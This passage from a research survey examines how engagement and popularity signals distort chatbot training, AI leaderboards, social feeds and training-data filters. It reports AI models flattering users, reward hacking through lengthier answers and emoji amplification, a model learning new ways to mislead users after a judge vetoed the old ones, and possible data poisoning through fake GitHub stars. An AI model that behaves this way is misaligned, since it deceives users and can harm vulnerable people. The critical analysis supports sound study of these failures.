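A/B tests are too slow to score every reply during training, so the team used reward models fitted mainly to data in which trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. The team then tracked how often these models scored a new version's replies higher than the previous version's.

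Version 12 was the one that failed. A reward model trained on conversations with the public preferred version 12's replies 70.7% of the time, above the 50–65% usual for successful versions, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in the laboratory, using an artificial "gold" score instead of the behaviour of real users.

A second reward model, fitted to conversations with staff and contractors, had rated version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning sign. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the user conversations behind the first reward model. They now treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning, and they cap the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

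Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling and improved engagement again. This is encouraging, but the rule is based on one failure among eight releases. The team also changed its data and its instructions to annotators after version 12, so the ceiling may not have caused the recovery. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as 70%.

The ceiling also limits only the size of each step. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 in Bradley–Terry scores. If a single reward model judged seven such steps in a row, the last version would beat the first about 94% of the time. To guard against this kind of drift, Meta collected new comparisons and retrained its reward models along the way.

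Retraining mattered because the reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' judgments of later live chats only 50–51% of the time, about the same as chance. Models trained on the newest batch matched them 63–67% of the time.

The team also built predictors of five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, tapping a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing a comment. Two of these, continuing and thumbs-ups, agreed closely with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

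- *Delayed feedback.* Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a predictor learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- *Ending bias.* Thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The team compares the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the goodbyes in the heart experiment.
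- *Uneven ratios.* The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and making images. A predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- *Earlier turns.* A user who is already happy may reward a poor reply, and predictors relied too much on the mood of earlier messages.

More reactions wouldn't remove these biases, because a larger dataset would contain the same patterns. The team kept the models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used them only as extra scores when choosing which generated replies to add to its training data. This pushes the chatbot toward high scores less strongly than rewarding them at every step of reinforcement learning, but popular habits still get into the data.

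Chatbots can also pick up bad habits from sources other than the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was imitating, and then amplifying, the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

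These results show how a company can raise engagement for several months without badly degrading the model. They are much weaker evidence about whether the extra engagement was good for people. The main measures of the characters' replies covered things such as refusals, preachiness, formatting and obedience to instructions, but not whether a character endorsed false or harmful beliefs. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and users seem to give hearts and thumbs-ups most readily for tone.

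### Clicks on advertisements

Reactions are a safer target when they are close to what the developer wants. Meta has a tool that rewrites advertisers' ad text, and its developers' stated aim was more engaging text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the tool's model on click-through rates, the share of views that lead to a click. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is now very old, and the trial took place in early 2024.

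The training data came from advertisers who had run several texts for the same ad. The picture, title and targeting criteria stayed the same, so a better picture could not explain why one text got more clicks. The researchers paired the texts, labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the results. Each label summarised the behaviour of thousands of people, whereas a heart records one person's reaction, which may be to something earlier in the conversation.

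In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States, the new model raised the click-through rate to about 3.3%, from about 3.1% with a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. The relative gain was 6.7%, with a margin of error from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its output.

Even here the model found a shortcut: it tended to write text that was too long, so the researchers added a penalty for length. Clicks are also a proxy, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Advertisers usually want purchases, but these are so rare that they make a much noisier signal. An ad that promised too much could attract clicks without selling anything, and the trial measured clicks and views, not sales or complaints.

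Two features of the set-up limited opportunities for gaming. An advertiser had to select each text, and could edit it, before Facebook users saw it. The model also trained only once, on past results, so its own ads did not feed back into its training. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of training as a next step, which would help the model adapt to new trends but remove the second protection.

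The developers also had a different relationship to the people giving feedback. They wanted to serve advertisers, but the clicks came from Facebook users. A click can therefore be a good signal for the advertiser even if it is weak evidence that the reader was glad to have clicked. A chatbot's developers want to serve the same person who gives the thumbs-up, so they have more reason to care when what users approve of differs from what benefits them.

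### What a short A/B test can miss

A/B tests give good evidence of whether a new version causes more hearts or return visits. Users may well have preferred HH, as OpenAI's test indicated, but the test included no measure detailed enough to show whether the model had become sycophantic.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI, after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, but researchers can use it to work out how large a test would have to be to detect a change in how common they are.

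Suppose a new version raised the share of such users from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group in the test needs roughly this many users:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The test would need about 34,000 users per group to detect a doubling of the share from 0.07% to 0.14%, and about 2.4 million per group to detect a rise of a tenth, to 0.077%. The smaller rise would still affect some 56,000 people. Both sample sizes assume that the company can recognise every case. In the spring of 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

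Short tests can also miss harm that develops slowly. A seven-day test, like those of Meta's characters, will count someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot in the third week as a satisfied user. The newspaper describes people who were caught up in conversations with ChatGPT for weeks or months. A longer test would help, but it would delay the release, and some unhappy users would stop using the product before the test ended.

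OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rise in daily use can include people who are doing badly, yet it appears as an improvement on measures such as depth or daily return.

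Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to HH alone, which was available for only a few days before GG became the default again. They also don't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without a chatbot. But they do show the value of examining individual cases, because such crises would barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of people. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, too, the average rating rose while the model harmed the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so.

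Public reaction can reveal problems that tests missed. Within two days of HH's release, users were posting examples of its flattery, including praise for a "soggy cereal cafe" that one had proposed as a joke. Flattery is easy to mock, so people noticed it quickly. Most users would have much less reason to complain about a subtle change that made a few others more dependent on the chatbot.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses part of the problem, since a user may come to regret advice that felt good at the time. But long-term signals are harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that retention is difficult to model because it depends only loosely on any particular reply. Retention also doesn't show whether people return because a chatbot is useful or because they find it hard to stop.

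### How laboratories now test for sycophancy

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI also trained against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real ones and used the score as a reward signal.

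On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies to real users. Sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The results from real users are useful because they don't depend on a fixed list of prompts.

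Training a model against a sycophancy score makes that score a target too. If the grader misses a subtle form of flattery, the model can learn to use it while its score improves, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned new ways to mislead users after a judge vetoed the old ones. An independent grader or a panel of people would test the model better than the grader that supplied the reward.

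OpenAI continued to learn from users' choices with GPT-5, which included a router, a component that decides which model should answer each message. The company trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred, along with measured correctness. Biased user preferences could therefore still affect which model a person got, even if they had no direct effect on how that model wrote.

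Commercial pressure continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor, and OpenAI later let customers choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*).

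Newer tests cover distress and dependence as well as flattery. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The next month, however, it found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

These tests concentrate on hard cases, so they can't show how often a problem occurs. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its fixed tests are close to a worst case, often using very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. Live measurements show how common a problem is and can detect changes in what users do. A company needs both, because a model can be safe in typical conversations and still fail the few people whose conversations have gone badly wrong.

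By 2026 OpenAI was also trying to estimate such rates before a release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used the pattern of conversations with an earlier model to predict how often the new one would break its rules. It expected 99.9534% of replies to comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies before other safeguards. The same approach could help with sycophancy if a grader can recognise it and people don't start using the new model differently.

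OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than the previous model on the emotional reliance test, one of its tests for users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from some of its most difficult real examples, and warns that the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

Anthropic also measures the opposite of sycophancy, "wet blanket" responses that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave wet blanket responses slightly more often. Measuring both is sensible because a model could get a perfect score for avoiding flattery by criticising everything.

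Long conversations need their own tests, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In one such test, Anthropic gives a newer Claude model a conversation that an older one handled badly and checks whether the newer model can change direction. Compared with a test that starts with a new question, this is closer to the situation of someone who has been talking to an agreeable chatbot for hours.

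Much of this testing, and some of the training, uses AI graders instead of users' votes. This removes the effect of users habitually tapping a heart at the end of a chat, but AI graders can also favor agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which automated judges scored replies by written criteria. When the criteria treated validation, deference or reduced correction as signs of supportiveness or courtesy, training could amplify that preference and lead the model to agree in its own replies. The claim does not apply to all criteria that value kindness, so a developer could still reward a model for correcting people politely.

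## Leaderboards, social feeds and datasets that rely on popularity

Popularity can distort leaderboards, social feeds and collections of training text even when nobody fakes a vote.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Arena, the site that ranks models by visitors' votes, lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, and Google tested 10. Developers could see all the results and publish only the one they liked.

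To see why this inflates scores, suppose a developer tests *N* identical copies of a model with a true score μ. Chance variation in the votes gives each measured score a typical error of σ. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the best measured score will on average be

$$\mu+\sigma\,m_N$$

where *m*_N is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. If the true score is 1,400 and the typical error is 10 points, the best of ten copies will score about 1,415 and the best of 27 about 1,420. A rival with a true score of 1,410 that submitted one model would usually rank below them.

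Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the lead can be genuine. If true scores and measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average variant. About half of that lead is luck, and new votes would remove that half.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

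LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher score. Margins of about 20 points imply a typical error of about 10, so picking the better of two copies would gain about 6 points on average.

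LMArena's operators had a stronger objection to the study's simulation. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from it, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which LMArena says the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in.

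A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the typical error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 14 points by chance. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require large real differences between the variants.

An 11-point gain can still change a model's rank. On Arena's general leaderboard for 16–22 November 2026, the models in seventh to tenth place scored between 1,501 and 1,503, according to IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ("Weekly AI model rankings"). An extra 11 points would have moved the tenth model up to fourth.

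Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, add that variants of one model usually make many of the same mistakes. On a fixed test, 27 related variants may therefore give only as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. This reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different questions.

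Yang and Chen also examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses test questions instead of votes. Only three gaps were statistically significant, even before any allowance for hidden testing, so the published order of most neighbouring pairs meant very little.

### What Arena's data is worth

Private tests also give developers the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9%. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from how the models are grouped.

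Old Arena prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some are repeated. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, giving each the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts collected from Arena. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

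| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests the training taught the model to answer Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable. But one exam can't show whether the model became more useful in other ways, and training on real users' questions is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot.

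LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result can't show whether a model would gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, a test can overstate the gains of a model trained for it, as happened with Han and colleagues' heart predictor. The experiment showed a large gain on ArenaHard but did not measure the gain on Arena.

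The two sides also disagree about whether such gains are a problem. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers optimise for millions of people's preferences. That would be true if voters reliably preferred the answers that served them best, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

Singh and colleagues found another problem with how Arena retired models. It had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although only 47 were on its official list of retired models. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based mostly on prompts in other languages.

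Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals'. They disclose this. They also ran private variants of their own for the experiments. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

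LMArena denies favouring any developer. It says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew private testing was available. The test counts fit either explanation, because large companies also have more variants to test.

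### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. An experimental version of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, had ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that the experimental version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

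Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules. Its early analysis of the votes suggested that the model's style and tone had influenced voters.

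The 30-place drop suggests how much tuning for voters can raise a model's rank. But Meta didn't publish a full account of how the versions differed, so some of the gap may reflect better answers. The Decoder also described the score differences between models as often marginal. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses results from many tests, ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, well below second place but still in the top fifth.

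Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports. People choosing a model couldn't download the one that had earned the inflated score, which was a bigger problem for them than the inflation itself.

### Arena's rules and influence in late 2026

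Arena's late-2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. If a developer releases a model after an anonymous test, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This rule is broader than the plan Arena announced in 2025, which covered only developers that tested more than ten variants at once.

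Other rules address the Maverick problem. If a developer wants a score to appear before a model's public release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

When a model is selected for its high score, collecting fresh votes removes the part of the score that came from luck, but not the part that came from pleasing voters. A developer can still tune a model for Arena's visitors as long as it releases the tuned version. Arena also still gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

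Developers can benefit from luck even without testing privately. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that submitting a public copy of a competitive model raises its developer's chance of having the top model, provided there are enough models and votes. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

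In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding. Hays and colleagues assumed that every voter followed the scoring model exactly, so the gains did not depend on dishonest or careless voting. The simulations show that copying can raise a model's rank, but they don't establish that developers have used it for that purpose.

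The rewards for a high rank have grown. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). By June 2026, Arena was taking in $100 million a year from selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its only direct competitor had closed in March. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

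Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. This is a reason to want outside checks, although it isn't evidence of bias. Such checks are partly possible because Arena publishes its scoring code and some of its data.

Votes may also be becoming less useful for distinguishing strong models. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered the general leaderboard in November 2026, it scored 1,503, the same as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. A visitor who asks a short question may not notice differences that appear only on long or difficult tasks. Arena has added leaderboards for work by AI agents, and in October it released an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI departs from human values in actual use.

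### Facebook's points for reactions

Social networks apply popularity to posts instead of models. A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, then sorts posts by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{the user takes action }k)$$

The predictions can be accurate and the feed still bad for users, because the company chooses the weights *w*_k.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said users had complained that posts from businesses and media were crowding out personal ones. Facebook's intended objective was contact between people who cared about each other, and it used a points system as a proxy. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the system from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.*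 A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

Under those weights, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a political post with 20 angry reactions and ten long comments would earn 400. Arguments produce many comments, so a quarrel between strangers could score higher than the family news users had asked for. Facebook adjusted the points for how closely people were connected, which reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

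Publishers and politicians noticed the change. In one internal report, a Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%. This self-reported shift is not experimental evidence, but it fits Campbell's law.

In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. It cut the weight of the angry reaction to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020, and then to zero in September of that year.

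After the final cut, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active on the site. The extra weight on anger had apparently done little or nothing to increase activity, Facebook's own measure of success. These results come from leaked documents that reporters summarised without saying how large the effects were, so outsiders can't check them properly.

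A later experiment had more mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation.

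Removing engagement ranking therefore didn't improve the feed in every respect. Other researchers pointed out a limitation of the result in 2024: Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the election period, so the ordinary feed in the experiment may have been better than usual. Three months is also a short time to change political attitudes that people have formed over many years.

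### What users wanted from Twitter

In 2023, Twitter published some of its ranking weights: 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report of abuse. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The ranking penalized posts likely to draw strong objections, but it had no direct measure of whether people were glad to have read a post.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected posts from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they compared posts that the engagement algorithm had chosen with the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated the emotions in each post, its hostility to political opponents, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

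Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected, and they said those posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

The study directly compares the same people's engagement with their stated wishes. Re-ranking the posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it could also reinforce echo chambers by showing people more from their own side. The study therefore does not show that stated wishes are always the better target. It measured which posts appeared and how people judged them, not lasting effects on their views.

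Two field experiments have since looked for such effects on X (formerly Twitter). *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 US users received either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative. The reverse switch had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly affected how users felt about the opposing party.

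The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The researchers suggest that this explains the asymmetry, because those follows then determined what the chronological feed showed. The feed had changed a signal that it would later use, much as the news recommender in Krueger and colleagues' simulation changed its own audience. X has revised its algorithm since 2023, so the direction of the political shift may have changed.

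In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved only those posts up or down the feed.

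Showing people less of this content made them feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them feel about 2 points colder. The effect is small, but the feeds were only partly adjusted, and only for a short time. It seems to conflict with the null results on polarisation from the other two experiments, possibly because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the amount of political content, and some of these effects may cancel out. The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings, but not how much of that effect comes from engagement ranking.

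### Training text chosen by upvotes

Popularity can also decide which text a language model is trained on. OpenAI built the training data for its model GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they kept only links with at least three karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. They took this as a sign that other people had found the link interesting, educational or funny. The final dataset contained about 8 million documents.

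GPT-2's filter also influenced GPT-3's training data. OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text that resembled trusted collections, including the one from Reddit, and used it to filter a much larger crawl of the web. A page could pass because it resembled pages popular on Reddit, even if no Reddit user had ever seen it.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this kind of filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and applied it to articles from US school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary awards. It is reasonable to infer that a model trained on the selected text serves some people worse, but the researchers did not train models to test this.

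Popularity can also be useful evidence. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues trained models on text chosen by different filters. One of the best filters was trained to recognise example answers to instructions and highly upvoted posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. Models trained on the text it selected scored 3.5 percentage points higher on a set of standard tests than models whose filters used more conventional examples of good writing. The comparison did not separate the effects of the upvotes, the instruction examples and the forum's clear style, so any of them may have contributed.

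### Code chosen by stars

Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can give a project a star, and some developers have treated stars as a sign of quality. PolyCoder, a code model from 2022, was trained only on projects with at least 50 stars.

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *SantaCoder*. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models to write Python, Java and JavaScript, using the same method but filtering the data differently. Keeping only files from projects with five or more GitHub stars made the models significantly worse at programming tasks, while removing more near-duplicate files made them better.

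Filtering by stars measurably harmed a trained model, even without fake stars. The experiment doesn't establish why. The filter may have hurt because it discards a great deal of varied code, or because a project can be popular for its usefulness without having code that is good to learn from. The models are also small and old, so the size of the loss may differ in current ones. The same research community dropped the filter for its next model, StarCoder. Instead, it sometimes put a project's approximate star count at the top of a file, so the model could learn what popular code looks like while still training on less popular code.

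GitHub stars can also be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues searched activity records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars, with a sharp increase in 2024. At the July peak that year, about 16% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars in the month were linked to suspected fake-star campaigns.

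Most of the campaigns promoted malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Some ordinary projects also seem to have bought stars, but the extra attention lasted less than two months. The counts are based on suspicious-looking behaviour, so they may include some innocent accounts and miss sellers who carefully imitate normal users.

Fake stars could cheaply lift a project containing malicious code past a threshold of five or 50 stars and into a training set. Hillel and colleagues' experiments with false feedback show that a small number of bad examples can teach a model to write insecure code. However, He and colleagues did not train a model on the projects they flagged, and GitHub had already deleted most of those projects. A dataset could include the deleted projects only if it was collected before their removal, for example during a fake-star campaign.

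## Tests of ways to make feedback harder to game

A remedy has to match the source of the distortion. A filter for fake votes would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, because the users who liked it were real and sincere. Vetoes on harmful outputs and Meta's ceiling on win rates limit what a system can do but don't change its incentive. Other methods try to change the incentive, or whose judgment counts and when.

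### Checking raters against a trusted reference

A common way to find unreliable raters is to compare them with one another. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, uses the pattern of agreement across the group to estimate how often each person errs, then gives more weight to those who seem reliable. This works when most raters are right, but if most share a bias, the method gives even more weight to the biased majority.

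Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, use spot checks instead. The system starts by trusting all raters equally. On about one step in ten, it also receives a reference score *z* from a source the designers trust, such as a safety rule. If rater *m* gave the score *y*, the system updates that rater's weight *w*:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\,e^{-\eta\,|y_m-z|}$$

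The constant η sets how quickly the system loses trust. The system then rescales the weights to add up to one and trains on the weighted average of the raters' scores.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that this works if honest raters are closer to the reference than biased ones by some margin γ on average. After *t* checks, the biased raters' total weight is at most

$$\frac{\text{number of biased raters}}{\text{number of honest raters}}\times e^{-\eta\gamma t}$$

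With eight biased raters, two honest ones, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, the limit falls below 3% after ten checks. The main theorem covers raters who adapt to avoid detection, and it assumes that the reference is right on average, with a typical error of σ. Any rater whose bias exceeds 2σ then loses influence, but a careful liar can keep biasing scores by less than 2σ, a margin that grows as the reference gets noisier.

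In one test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava worth −50. Four-fifths of the simulated raters were biased, giving 10 points for a worthless "candy" square and only −1 for lava. Agents trained on the average or median rating went for the candy, while the agent with spot checks learned a safe route. The biased raters' score for lava was 49 points from the reference, so at η = 0.5 a single check cut their weight to almost zero.

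The method therefore worked only if the raters were wrong about something the designers could check. A rater who scored lava correctly and exaggerated only the candy would have passed a check limited to lava. Sycophancy may often go undetected in the same way, because people who reliably mark down a wrong date may still prefer flattering advice, and nobody has an answer key for advice.

Another test used a simulated one-legged robot and ten raters, eight of whom rewarded it for standing still. With spot checks, the robot learned to hop about as well as one trained on the true reward. The description of the test mentions a simpler check for forward movement, but the published settings list the true reward itself as the reference for the spot checks, and a chatbot developer has no true reward to check against.

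When the agent chose repeatedly among ten options, Dawid–Skene did best with 20% of raters biased but failed once most were biased. Spot checks still worked at 80%, but every method failed at 100% because no honest raters were left. All these raters were simulated, and they scored every step. Real users don't rate replies that often, which also limits Kleine Buening and colleagues' strategyproof method.

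### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty without checking answers against a known truth. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

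Suppose 100 people judge a chatbot's legal advice, and 70 call it sound while 30 call it unsound. On average, they had predicted 85% and 15%. The scores are

$$\text{unsound: }\ln\frac{0.30}{0.15}\approx 0.69\qquad\qquad \text{sound: }\ln\frac{0.70}{0.85}\approx -0.19$$

The minority answer earns more because it is twice as common as people predicted.

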